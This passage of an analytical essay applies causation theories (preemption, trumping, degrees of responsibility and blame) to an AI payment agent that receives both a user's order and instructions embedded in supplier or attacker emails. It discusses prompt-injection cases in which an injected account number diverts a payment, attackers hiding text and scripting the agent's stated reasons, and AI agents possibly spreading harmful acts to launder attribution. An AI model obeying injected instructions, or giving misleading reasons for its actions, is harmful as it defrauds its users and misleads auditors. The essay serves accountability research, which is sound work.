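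Earlier in the process, two requests might still give the payment a higher probability than one. Lewis considers intermediate events that depend on both factors and lead to the outcome, and suggests that each factor can cause the outcome through them. But he has to assume that if the intermediate event had not happened, nothing similar would have replaced it. This is hard to accept for an agent, because without the email the probability of payment might have been 97% instead of 99%, and the agent would very likely have paid anyway.

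### Which feature of the payment?

We can ask a more exact question about the event instead of describing it more exactly. Contrastive accounts of causation do this by naming alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes three versions. One adds an alternative to the cause, one to the effect, and Schaffer's to both: "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*".

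In Case D, the equation R = min(U, D) makes the user's request and the email that substituted another account both but-for causes of the diverted payment. We can distinguish them by replacing R with a variable P for where the money goes, with three possible values: nowhere, the supplier's account or the other account.

| What we remove | Where the money goes | What the difference explains |
|---|---|---|
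| Nothing | The other account | |
| The user's request | Nowhere | Why the agent made a payment rather than none |
| The substitution in the email | The supplier's account | Why the money went to the other account rather than the supplier's |

The user's request does not explain the choice of account, because without the request the money still would not have gone to the supplier. The agent would have made a payment without the email, so the email does not explain why there was a payment.

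In a legal dispute, the relevant answer can depend on the choice of alternative. Schaffer, in *Contrastive causation in the law*, argues that the law implicitly compares what happened with a particular replacement outcome, not just with the absence of the harm. In case D the firm has lost $2,400 and still owes the supplier, so the natural comparison is with a payment that reached the supplier. If the attacker argued that no money would have moved without the user's request, that would be true, but it would not explain why the payment failed to reach the supplier.

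The alternatives have to be specific enough to give a definite answer. *Causation and contrast classes* allows a class of alternatives to the cause and another to the effect, but treats causation as well defined only if all or none of the alternatives to the cause are suitably related to the alternatives to the effect. In case D, "if the email had been different" is too broad, because the money would have gone to the supplier if the email had contained no account number, but to a third account if it had contained that account's number.

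The same approach works in a variant of case C where the requests differ in detail. On Monday the user tells the agent to pay the supplier $2,400 on Friday. In its email, the supplier asks for $2,460 immediately, including a late fee. The agent, which follows anyone's instructions, pays $2,460 on Monday.

| Feature | What happened | User's order alone | Email alone | Source of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
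| Act | A payment | A payment | A payment | Either was enough |
| Recipient | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier | Either was enough |
| Amount | $2,460 | $2,400 | $2,460 | The email |
| Timing | Monday | Friday | Monday | The email |

Whether the payment is attributed to the principal or the email depends on which feature of it caused the harm. The act and the recipient are overdetermined, since either request was enough to produce them, but the extra $60 and the early date come from the email alone. If paying on Monday overdrew the firm's account, the email caused the bank's overdraft fee. If the firm had already paid the invoice, most of the loss comes from paying at all, which either request was enough to cause.

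An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what can go wrong if we do not separate an event's features. Tom puts potassium salt in a fireplace, Dick throws in a match, and a purple fire spreads and burns Harry to death. The salt affected only the fire's colour, which did Harry no harm, so it did not cause his death. We could wrongly conclude that it did by reasoning that the salt caused the purple fire and the purple fire caused the death. Likewise, an email that changed only a payment's memo line would not be a cause of the overdraft that the payment produced.

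Philosophers disagree about whether features of an action have their own causes. In Lewis's example, John is tense and says "hello" too loudly. His tension caused him to say it loudly, but did not cause him to say it. Donald Davidson held that there is only one event, which the tension caused, and that the loudness matters only to how we explain it. An auditor doesn't have to settle this, because even on Davidson's view an explanation has to mention the right feature.

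### Each request, or only the two together?

The two requests agree on the act and the recipient, so these remain overdetermined. Schaffer uses "individualism" for the view that each overdetermining factor is a cause, and "collectivism" for the view that only their sum is. The but-for test leads to collectivism, since the payment depends on the two requests together but not on either one alone.

Schaffer defends individualism and lists J. L. Mackie and Lewis among the collectivists, but Lewis's position was less firm. In 1986 he was content to let whichever theory did best on clearer cases decide this one. He added that even if neither factor is a cause, the larger event made up of both is one.

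Schaffer's main argument is that each factor does everything we expect of a cause. When two vandals throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, knowing about one throw is enough to predict and explain the broken glass. Throwing that rock faster would have broken the window sooner. And neither vandal could escape blame by pointing to the other.

D. H. Mellor objected that a cause has to make its effect more likely, and that one rock cannot do this if the other is already certain to break the window. Schaffer replied that undisputed causes can also fail this test. If a weak thrower's attempt keeps a strong thrower from trying, it may lower the chance that the window breaks, even if the weak thrower's rock then breaks it.

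Schaffer also argues that collectivists cannot explain what each rock does. If each rock causes nothing by itself, it is mysterious how two together can break a window. If each rock causes part of the breakage, it is hard to deny that each is a cause, because its contribution was enough to break the window alone.

Another of Schaffer's arguments is less convincing for AI agents. He points out that a complete process runs from each throw to the broken window. The two rocks follow separate paths, but the two requests enter a single context, and the model computes its output from all of it. The newsletter is in that context too, so it is also connected to the payment. Schaffer excludes trivial connections by requiring that a cause be essential to the process that produced the effect. To apply this requirement to an agent, we would need to know which parts of the model's computation led it to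 pay.

The wording of a case can influence how people judge it. Schaffer observes that we tend to think of nine riflemen as separate causes but one firing squad as a single cause. An incident report could have a similar effect, depending on whether it refers to "the user's order and the supplier's email" or "the instructions in the agent's context".

Naming the pair as the cause is not enough for legal purposes. Schaffer cites Tony Honoré's point that the law has to establish each person's responsibility independently unless they act in concert. Honoré finds it intuitively clear that if two huntsmen independently shoot and kill someone at the same moment, each should be held responsible. The user and the honest supplier in case C did not act in concert, so a court would have to consider each of them separately.

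*Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* argues that writers on causation have used two different concepts and need to keep them apart. This seems right for case C. Both requests contributed to the payment, which is what matters if the firm wants to know whose instructions its agent acts on. But if it wants to know how it could have avoided paying twice, neither request made the difference, because correcting the user's mistake would not have prevented the payment unless the firm had also stopped the agent from acting on the supplier's reminder.

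## When one instruction acts and the other is only a backup

In case C, an agent that would pay at either party's request may have acted on only one request. Suppose it looks for instructions in the supplier's email only when the user has given none. Then the user's order produced the payment, and the email was a backup. This is preemption, and people's judgments about it are firmer than those about overdetermination. Lewis therefore treats it in *Causation as Influence* as a severe test for theories of causation, which have to count one factor as a cause and the other as not.

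### Two rocks and one bottle

In Hall's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both aim well. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle stood. This is an example of late preemption, in which the backup process is still under way when the effect happens, and the effect itself cuts the process off. In early preemption, something stops the backup sooner, as when Billy doesn't throw because he sees Suzy throw.

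The but-for test fails in both versions because the bottle would have broken without Suzy. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) shows that the obvious structural model fails too. In that model, ST = 1 when Suzy throws, BT = 1 when Billy throws, BS = 1 when the bottle shatters, and BS = max(ST, BT). This is the same equation as for the forest fire, and it would also hold if the two rocks had hit the bottle together.

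One repair is to give BS three values: unbroken, shattered by Suzy's rock and shattered by Billy's. Halpern and Pearl say that this "borders on cheating", because we have to know the cause already to fill in the value. They prefer to add two variables. SH = 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH = 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is intact:

- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

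Halpern and Pearl give a model with separate variables for each moment, which addresses the possible objection that these equations also assume the answer by putting Suzy first. In this model, a throw hits the bottle if the bottle is not already broken, and a broken bottle stays broken. The same equations apply to both throwers, so Suzy's priority comes entirely from the fact that she threw first. Someone could establish that by timing the throws, without making any judgment about causes.

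Late preemption in an agent can be just as easy to establish. Suppose the agent pays at 9:01 on the user's order, opens the supplier's reminder at 9:05, starts to prepare a payment, and stops when it finds a ledger entry marking the invoice as paid. That entry corresponds to the broken bottle. The reminder entered the agent's context at 9:05, so its presence there cannot have contributed to the payment at 9:01. The difficult cases are those in which both requests were in the context before the agent acted.

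### An agent with two plans

Suppose that an agent forms a plan before it acts. Let P = 1 if it forms a plan to pay from the user's request, and let Q = 1 if it forms one from the document, which it does only if P is absent:

- P = U
- Q = min(D, 1 − P), or "D and not P"
- A = max(P, Q), or "P or Q"

These equations are the same as the ones for the rocks, except for the letters. Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, gives a version of the trainee assassin story with the same structure, in which the trainee does shoot and the supervisor is only a backup.

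In case C, both requests are present, so P = 1, Q = 0 and A = 1. We can now apply the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets us freeze variables at their actual values:

1. Set U to 0 and let everything else follow. P becomes 0, so Q becomes 1, and the agent still pays. The user's request is not a but-for cause.
2. Set U to 0 again, but hold Q at its actual value of 0. Both plans are now absent and the agent does not pay. The user's request is therefore a cause.
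3. Set D to 0 instead. P is still 1, so the agent pays, and it also pays if we freeze P, Q or both. The email is not a cause.

The email isn't part of a cause either. To stop the payment, we have to change the user's request or the plan that came from it. Each is a cause by itself, so the minimality clause rules out any larger combination that adds the email.

In step 2, the user has asked for nothing and the supplier has demanded payment, but an agent that normally obeys such demands forms no plan. This run is strange, but the step holds fixed the fact that, in the actual run, the agent never formed a plan from the email, just as Halpern holds BH at 0 because Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

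Finding the cause does not tell the firm how it could have avoided the payment. In Fischer's terms, the user's request is a "path-changing" cause. Removing it changes the route to the payment, but preventing the payment also requires blocking the other route.

### Testing each request alone

Compare this agent with one that acts on both requests at once, where A = max(U, D).

| U | D | A, if the agent acts on both at once | P | Q | A, if the email is a backup |
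|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns for A are identical. They would also match the column for an agent that puts the email first and treats the user as the backup, with Q = D and P = min(U, 1 − Q). But under the modified definition, the cause of the payment in case C is different for each agent. If the agent acts on both requests, the cause is the pair of requests. If it puts the user first, the cause is the user's request, and if it puts the email first, the cause is the email. An investigator who can only remove requests and watch for a payment will get the same results from all three agents, even after repeated tests. To tell them apart, the investigator needs a record of what happened between the requests and the payment.

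Dyrkolbotn proposes a default for when such a record is missing. Under his "principle of presumption", we may treat a possible cause as preempted only if independent evidence supports doing so. He argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate this principle. The principle is useful in disputes. Without it, the supplier could build a model in which the email was the backup, the user could build one in which the user's order was the backup, and both models would fit every test. But the principle only determines who has to produce evidence and doesn't show how the agent worked.

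### What could serve as the record

A record can serve the same function as P and Q only if it differs according to which request the agent acted on and the payment depends on what it records. A note that the agent writes but never uses may meet the first condition without meeting the second.

The order of events is the best candidate for telling which instruction the agent acted on. If a developer makes the agent write its plan before it opens the inbox, and the plan already includes the payment, the email did not put it there. The software around the model can log this order without access to the model's internal workings. The log is less informative if the agent can revise its plan after reading the email, because the email may then have kept the agent from dropping the payment.

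Details of the payment can also help show which instruction the agent acted on. A reference number that appears only in the email shows that the email affected the tool call. However, the agent may have decided to pay because the user told it to, and then searched the inbox for a reference number, as in case B, where a document fills in a detail of an errand the user set.

The remaining place to look is inside the model. A language model is not designed with a labelled component for plans that come from emails, but researchers might find a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model acts on an email and not when it acts on its user's order. To show that this pattern was Q, they would have to suppress it and check that the agent stopped paying at suppliers' requests but kept paying at the user's. They might instead find no such pattern, because the model combines the two requests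 from the start. In that case the two-plan model would be false of that agent, and the payment would be closer to ordinary overdetermination or joint causation.

### The agent's stated reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and any of them can produce an explanation afterwards. A statement in either, such as "The user asked me to pay this invoice", is weak evidence that P = 1, for several reasons.

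An explanation written after the payment cannot have helped cause it. The model produces the explanation from a context that contains the user's order, the email and the completed payment, and it could write the same sentence whichever request it had acted on. In case C, the sentence is also true in every version of the case, since the user did ask.

Reasoning written before the payment may or may not be part of the process that produced it. The two requests may lead the model both to write a justification and to pay, without the payment depending on the justification. An investigator can test this by deleting the sentence about the user, or replacing it with one about the email, and letting the agent continue from there. If the agent makes the same payment anyway, the sentence was not a record of what produced the payment. If the payment changes, the written reasoning affected it and deserves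 more weight as evidence, though the email may still have influenced what the model wrote.

Developers also train models to give their principals' instructions priority, which may make a model more likely to cite the user whatever it acted on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model cites the user in 95% of the runs in which it acted on the user's order and in 80% of those in which it acted on the email. It cites the email in the remaining 5% and 20%. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a citation of the user raises the probability that the agent acted on the user's order only from 50% to about 54%, while a citation of the email raises the probability that it acted on the email from 50% to 80%. A statement that goes against the model's training can therefore be much better evidence than one that conforms to it. This does not hold if the email came from an attacker, who can include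 text telling the agent what reasons to give.

### Two officers and one order

In the two-plan model, the backup never starts. But Schaffer argued in *Trumping Preemption* (2000) that one factor can preempt another even when nothing interrupts either of them. He imagines a law of magic under which the first spell cast on any day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell at six, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Schaffer holds that Merlin's spell is a cause and Morgana's is not, because under the law only the first spell takes effect.

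Another of Schaffer's examples, which he credits to Bas van Fraassen, is closer to an agent's situation. A major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" at the same moment, and a corporal charges. Soldiers obey the higher rank when orders conflict. Although these orders agree, Schaffer concludes that only the major caused the charge.

Lewis agreed, and explained the difference by what he called influence. If the major had shouted "Retreat!" or "Take cover!" instead, the soldiers would have done that. If the sergeant had shouted something else while the major's order stayed the same, they would still have advanced. Lewis said that we do not know whether hearing the major blocks the sergeant's order somewhere in a soldier's brain, but his account gives the same answer either way. Schaffer published a criticism of the influence account in 2001.

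Structural models can reproduce this result, depending on the definition of causation and on which orders were possible. In Beckers's *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), the major can order a charge, order a halt or stay silent, and the corporal follows the sergeant only if the major is silent. Under the modified definition, the major's order is a cause because a halt order would have prevented the charge. The sergeant's order is not a cause, because changing it makes no difference while the major's order stands. If the major's only alternative had been silence, the charge would have been overdetermined, and the sergeant's order would have been part of the cause, together with the major's.

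Beckers's own definition excludes the sergeant for a different reason. The sergeant's order is sufficient for the charge only in combination with the major's order, which is sufficient whatever the sergeant shouts.

The original and updated definitions count both officers as causes, since they let us imagine a silent major. *What caused what?* (2017) treats this as a result that arguably conflicts with intuition. Halpern and Pearl defend it. They think that both orders are causes in the most obvious model of the story, and that anyone who says otherwise has to explain how the trumping works. They describe three ways in which the corporal might direct his attention:

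| What the corporal does | Who caused the charge, according to Halpern and Pearl |
|---|---|
| Responds to both orders in a single step | Both officers |
| Checks whether the major has spoken and, if so, ignores the sergeant | The major |
| Checks whether the orders conflict and, if not, attends to the sergeant | The sergeant |

As long as the corporal also obeys an officer who speaks alone, he behaves the same way in all three rows, whatever the officers shout. Lewis's test would therefore pick out the major every time, even when the corporal was listening to the sergeant.

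Halpern and Pearl's definition implies that when the corporal checks for conflict, the major's order is a cause of the charge alongside the sergeant's. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the orders would have conflicted and the major would have prevailed, so the charge depended on his order. This differs slightly from the answer Halpern and Pearl give.

The corporal who checks for the major first has the same structure as the two-plan agent. The sergeant's order has no effect once the major speaks, just as Q is 0 whenever P is 1. In *A Closer Look at Trumping*, Bernstein argues that every supposed case of trumping becomes something more familiar once we describe the mechanism in detail. Her example is a safe that receives one lock command at 6 a.m. and another at noon, and locks at midnight in response to whichever command came first that day.

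- If the safe commits itself to the first command at 6 a.m. and disables any later one, this is early preemption.
- If it keeps both commands until midnight and then compares their timestamps, both processes have reached it intact. Bernstein calls this asymmetric overdetermination, and the noon command "a funny sort of cause".

She reports that Christopher Hitchcock, and also Paul and Hall, treat trumping simply as overdetermination. One of their reasons, which she shares, is that a complete process able to produce the effect looks like a cause regardless of the rule about rank. Schaffer would reply that the rule is what distinguishes the two orders. Fischer also counts both orders as causes, but of different kinds. On his definitions, the major's order is a "total" cause if the major could have ordered a halt, since changing that order alone would have prevented the charge. The sergeant's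 order is only a "contributing" cause, because it makes a difference only if we suppose that the major was silent.

For an agent, Bernstein's approach is the most useful of these because it replaces a disagreement about the word "cause" with a question someone can investigate, namely when the lower-ranking instruction lost its effect. If the software around the model deletes suppliers' requests whenever the user has given an order, the supplier's email is an early preempted backup. If the model reads both requests and some learned preference for the user decides between them late in its computation, there is a stronger case for calling the email a cause.

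### Models that rank instructions

AI developers train models to follow rankings much like the army's, such as OpenAI's levels of authority. Suppose a firm's standing instruction to its agent is to pay approved invoices when they arrive, and an employee tells the agent to pay one of them. The agent is supposed to obey both the firm and the employee. If the standing instruction ranks higher, the employee is in the sergeant's position, and the employee's authority counts only when the firm has said nothing on the matter.

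The supplier in case C has no rank. Under Anthropic's rule for third-party content, the email's demand is only information, even when the user is silent. An agent that followed the rule perfectly would have A = U, so the email would not be a backup. The email can become a backup if the user delegates the decision to it, or if the model does not follow the rule reliably.

In the live tests by Ahad and colleagues, the unauthorized outcome still occurred in some runs even with a defence. Rank therefore affects what a model is likely to do but doesn't determine it, so the model is only partly like the corporal. The sergeant's order makes no difference as long as the major gives one. With a language model, changing the email while the user's order stays the same will change the outcome in some runs, so the email has influence in Lewis's sense.

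Suppose an agent follows its user in three runs out of four and otherwise follows the email. When both instruct it to pay, it pays every time. Under the modified definition, the user's order is the cause in about three-quarters of those runs, because the agent would not have paid if the user had forbidden it. In the other quarter, the email is the cause, because the agent would not have paid if the email had forbidden it. An ordinary log doesn't show which instruction the agent followed in a given run.

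The proportions from tests like those of Ahad and colleagues may not carry over to case C. Attackers write their text to override the user, whereas an honest supplier writing a reminder does not. Also, when a run ends without the unauthorized outcome, the agent did not necessarily obey its user, since it may have stopped or made some other mistake. And the model may resemble the corporal who attends to the sergeant unless the orders conflict. Training that rewards a model for choosing correctly in conflicts does not determine which request it acts on when there is no conflict.

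In all these stories, the corporal also obeys one particular officer or fully obeys both. A model may instead combine the two requests into a single probability of paying. The question of whose order the agent obeyed may then have no answer, although an investigator could still measure how much each request changed the probability.

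## Degrees of responsibility and blame

The definitions of actual causation give yes-or-no answers, which can hide differences that matter. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory under the original Halpern-Pearl definition. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters is also a cause, but a single vote mattered more in the close election. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, therefore replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number from 0 to 1.

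### How close a factor was to being decisive

Under the original definition, a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we have to change to reach a permitted contingency in which the outcome depends on the factor. If the factor is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0.

In the 11–0 election, one voter's switch makes the result 10–1 but doesn't change the winner. If five others switch first, the result is 6–5, and any one of the remaining six can change the winner by switching. So k = 5, and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 1001–0 election, each voter's degree would be 1/501. In a 6–5 election, every winning voter is already decisive and has degree 1, while the people who voted for the loser have degree 0.

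Suppose the agent in case C pays at anyone's request. The user's order becomes decisive after one change, removing the email, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the email's degree is also 1/2. If the agent is instead the cautious one that needs both requests, each request is already decisive and has degree 1.

In cases of preemption, the degree of responsibility depends on which contingencies we allow. An email that is only a backup has degree 0. The user's order has degree 1 if we may remove it while keeping the email's plan absent, which does not count as a change because the plan was actually absent. But Chockler and Halpern point out that such a contingency may be unreasonable, since in the two-rocks example it would require Billy's accurate throw to miss. If we rule it out, the order is decisive only once we remove the email, so the order's degree falls to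 1/2.

| Agent in case C | User's order | Supplier's email | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either request is enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both requests are needed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Email is a backup, all contingencies allowed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Email is a backup, unreasonable contingency ruled out | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

These degrees are not shares of a total. If the cautious agent pays the same invoice twice, a firm that charged the user and the supplier according to their degrees would collect $4,800 for a loss of $2,400. The degrees in the first row happen to add up to 1, but that doesn't justify an equal split, because each 1/2 means only that one other thing would have had to be different. Dividing a total requires another method, such as the Shapley value from game theory, which *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026)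 uses to allocate responsibility.

The degree is easier to interpret in engineering. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, because a component with degree 1 for a good outcome is a single point of failure. If three components each have degree 1/3, the system can lose any two of them.

In case D, the degree of responsibility does not distinguish the victim from the thief. The user's request and the email are both but-for causes of the diversion, so both have degree 1. The same is true of the user's words and the document in cases B and E.

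### Counting frozen variables

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition doesn't allow us to give other variables new values, so there are no changes to count as k. *AUDITA* instead uses the formula 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of factors in the cause and |W| is the number of variables frozen at their actual values. If either request is enough in case C, the cause is the pair of requests and nothing is frozen, so each request again has degree 1/2. In the 11–0 election, the causes are groups of six voters, which gives 1/6 as before. The two formulas give the same results here because the other members of the cause are the variables we would change under the original formula. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) reports that Halpern has also extended the degree of responsibility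 to his later definitions.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, argue that the degree of responsibility does not apply under the modified definition, because it was meant to count variables with non-actual values and the modified definition has none. They report the number of frozen variables as a separate figure, not as a degree of responsibility.

This is partly a disagreement about a label, but the numbers can differ when there is a backup. The original formula doesn't count variables held at their actual values, whereas the formula in *AUDITA* does. Under the *AUDITA* formula, the user's order in the two-plan agent has degree 1/2 even if we allow every contingency. If there were three backup emails, we would have to hold three missing plans fixed, and the order's degree would fall to 1/4, although the agent acted on none of the emails. Sardianos and colleagues seem right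 to keep the figures separate, since the number of unused backups has little to do with how responsible the person is whose order the agent followed.

*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) divides 1 by the size of the smallest cause that contains the factor, without counting frozen variables. For quantities, it also proposes 1/(1 + d), where d is how far the values would have had to move to change the outcome. The result depends on the units of d. If a payment of $2,460 overdrew the firm's account by $60, the amount's degree of responsibility for the overdraft is about 0.016 when d is measured in dollars and 0.625 when it is measured in hundreds of dollars.

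### Agents that act more than once

Triantafyllou and colleagues study groups of agents that make a series of decisions with limited information. They start from a version of the degree of responsibility in which an agent's score is m/n, where m is the number of the agent's own actions in a cause and n is the total number of actions in that cause and its contingency. The agent gets the highest score that any cause and contingency gives.

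Their example shows how persistence can lower the score. An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes the first. If he would have done nothing at the second chance, the poisoning is decisive and his degree is 1. If he would have tried again, the poisoning is decisive only if we also stop the second attempt, so his degree is 1/2. Similarly, a payment agent that automatically retries failed transfers would score lower for a wrong payment than an agent that tries only once. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by excluding an agent's own actions from the contingency when counting n, so that both assassins have degree 1.

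They also object to some causes the modified definition identifies. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who has seen this poisons the wine instead. If we hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed, the victim would have survived had the antidote been in the wine, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink lacked the antidote. A firm that filters its email could be in the same position if an attacker notices the filter and plants the text on a web page instead.

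To avoid such results, Triantafyllou and colleagues require that a cause and its contingency together contain nothing unnecessary. They also count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined scenario. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, enforcing these two requirements changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% under one attribution method and up to 112% under another. Two auditors who agree on every fact of a run could therefore report very different degrees of responsibility.

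*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lesperance) combines causal responsibility with strategic responsibility, which concerns what a party could have brought about or prevented. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares methods for dividing blame for a group's overall performance, and concludes that none is best because the properties people want from such a method conflict.

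### What a party knew

A degree of responsibility takes the facts as known, but the user in case D did not know what the email contained. Chockler and Halpern handle this with a separate measure. A party's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given its beliefs before it acted:

blame = sum, over every situation the party considered possible, of (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation)

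In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten excellent marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, the other nine hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But each of them thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that he had the live bullets, so each has degree of blame 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that he had blanks, his degree of responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

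The user in case D is in a similar position to that marksman. Suppose the user believes that one invoice email in a thousand contains a false account number and that the agent will pay whatever account the email gives. If the number is false, the user's request has degree of responsibility 1 for the diversion. Otherwise the money reaches the supplier and the degree is 0, so the user's degree of blame is 1/1000. A user who had never heard of such attacks would have no blame.

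A court may ask instead what the user should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know about the danger, his blame relative to his actual beliefs is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the side effect was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. His blame is high relative to the beliefs he would then have had.

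Suppose the firm's bank had warned the user the day before that someone had broken into this supplier's mailbox. A user who took the warning seriously might have put the chance of a false account number at one half, which would make the blame relative to those beliefs 1/2. Without a warning, even a careful user might have had no reason for suspicion, because attackers can hide text from human readers and opening the email would have revealed nothing. The formula can use either set of beliefs but doesn't determine which is appropriate. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories have used both, as well as the beliefs a party has after the event.

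### Intention and certainty

Expected responsibility gives an odd result for the attacker. Suppose he sends the same email to many firms and expects it to work on one in fifty. His degree of blame for the diverted payment is 1/50, far below that of the user who ignored the bank's warning. The measure does not account for his intent, which Chockler and Halpern say they left out by design.

Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner added a definition of intention in 2018. Roughly, a party intends an outcome if bringing it about was part of the reason for the action. The test is whether the party would have been content to do something else if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. If the money had been certain to reach the attacker's account, he would have had no reason to send the email, so he intended the diversion, however unlikely it was to succeed. If the supplier had been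 certain to get its $2,400, the user would have had no reason to instruct the agent, so the user intended the supplier to be paid. The diversion played no part in the user's reasons.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately, by how much the party believed its action would raise the probability of the outcome. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, argues that this is not enough when the outcome is certain anyway. If every member of a firing squad is sure that the others will shoot, nobody raises the probability of the prisoner's death, so by this measure nobody is responsible for it.

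Beckers's own definition has a causal condition and an epistemic one, which concerns the party's beliefs. The causal condition is that the action caused the outcome under his Counterfactual NESS definition. The epistemic condition is that, as far as the party believed, some alternative action would have done one of the following:

- made the outcome less likely
- left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the party would be a cause of it

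The second option covers the firing squad, because each member could have held fire without making the death more likely. It also covers case C. Suppose the user was sure that the agent would pay on the supplier's reminder, and the supplier was sure that it would pay on the user's order. Neither thought their own request made the payment more likely, but either could have avoided being a cause of it by staying silent, so both are responsible for the payment. However, a user who had forgotten the first payment did not expect a duplicate, and so fails the epistemic condition for responsibility for the duplicate.

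The order of the two options matters. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, whose earlier account Beckers builds on, consider only the probability of being a cause. Beckers objects with the example of a bomb that has two switches. An assassin believes there is a 60% chance that his partner's switch will set it off, and throws his own to make the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, throwing his switch makes him a cause only if his partner does nothing (40% probability), while leaving it alone would make him a cause if his partner acts (60%). He has minimized his chance of being a cause by guaranteeing the explosion, and it would be absurd to excuse him for that.

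Beckers also assumes that a party controls its action, and he treats an AI system as controlling any action that results from the correct operation of its program. An agent that obeys injected text is arguably still running its program correctly, so this condition would rarely excuse it. It could still fail the epistemic condition if nothing in its context made the false account number seem suspicious.

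### Adding more contributors

A common objection to the Chockler-Halpern degree is that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people join in. If two people each shoot a victim fatally at the same moment, each has degree 1/2. If ten do, each has degree 1/10, although nobody has behaved any better. Sardianos and colleagues warn that AI agents could engage in "attribution laundering" by spreading a harmful act over many interchangeable agents, so that none of them is decisive.

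The degree of blame does not help here. If all ten marksmen have live bullets and know it, each has degree of blame 1/10, the same as in the squad with a single live rifle, where nine of the ten did not harm the prisoner.

Scoring people and organisations instead of separate messages removes one version of the problem. If an attacker plants the same instruction on a hundred web pages and any one of them would be enough, each page has a degree of responsibility of 1/100. But the attacker wrote every part of the cause, so the attacker's score under the m/n formula is 100/100, or 1. Scoring this way does not solve the problem if a hundred unconnected people each plant an instruction.

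Proportional accounts instead divide a fixed total among the contributors. Braham and van Hees proposed one in 2009 that measures how often each party's action is a necessary element of a sufficient set, as a proportion of the total for all parties. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman argued in 2017 that a defendant should be liable for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to it. When the contributors' positions are symmetrical, a proportional account gives them equal shares.

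| Situation | Chockler-Halpern degree of each contributor | Proportional share of each |
|---|---|---|
| Two requests, either enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two requests, both needed | 1 | 1/2 |
| Election won 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Election won 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Election won 1001–0 | 1/501 | 1/1001 |

Proportional shares therefore shrink even faster in the one-sided elections. They also shrink when every contributor is necessary. If a payment needs the approval of ten managers and all ten approve a fraudulent one, each has a share of 1/10, although any of them could have stopped the payment. The Chockler-Halpern degree is 1 for each manager, which is more useful to a firm that wants to know who could have prevented the loss. Proportional shares are better for dividing the loss among the managers, because they add up to the whole amount.

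Bernstein argued in 2017 that the leading theories of causation do not capture the causal differences that matter when we judge people morally. The example of the ten marksmen supports her view. The number of other live rifles changes how close each man was to being decisive, but it is hard to see why it should change his moral responsibility.

Beckers's graded measure deals with this case better. It takes how much an action raised the probability of the outcome and adds a weight, α, times how much the action raised the agent's probability of being a cause. A marksman who is sure that the others will kill the prisoner adds nothing to the probability of death, but raises his own probability of being a cause from 0 to 1. His degree is therefore α, however many others shoot. Beckers does not fix a value for α, so someone still has to choose one.

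### How people judge responsibility

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgments follow the Chockler-Halpern degree. *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier experiments in which participants held people more responsible the closer their actions were to being decisive. It also lists other influences, including whether an action was normal and whether it was physically connected to the outcome.

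Their own four experiments were about political committees voting on policies. In the first, participants rated how important a member's vote was for the outcome and how surprising it was. These ratings accurately predicted how much responsibility participants assigned in the second. In the last two, which asked about moral judgments, importance mattered more for responsibility and surprise mattered more for wrongfulness. A vote can be surprising because it goes against the member's party, for example, regardless of how many other votes would have had to change.

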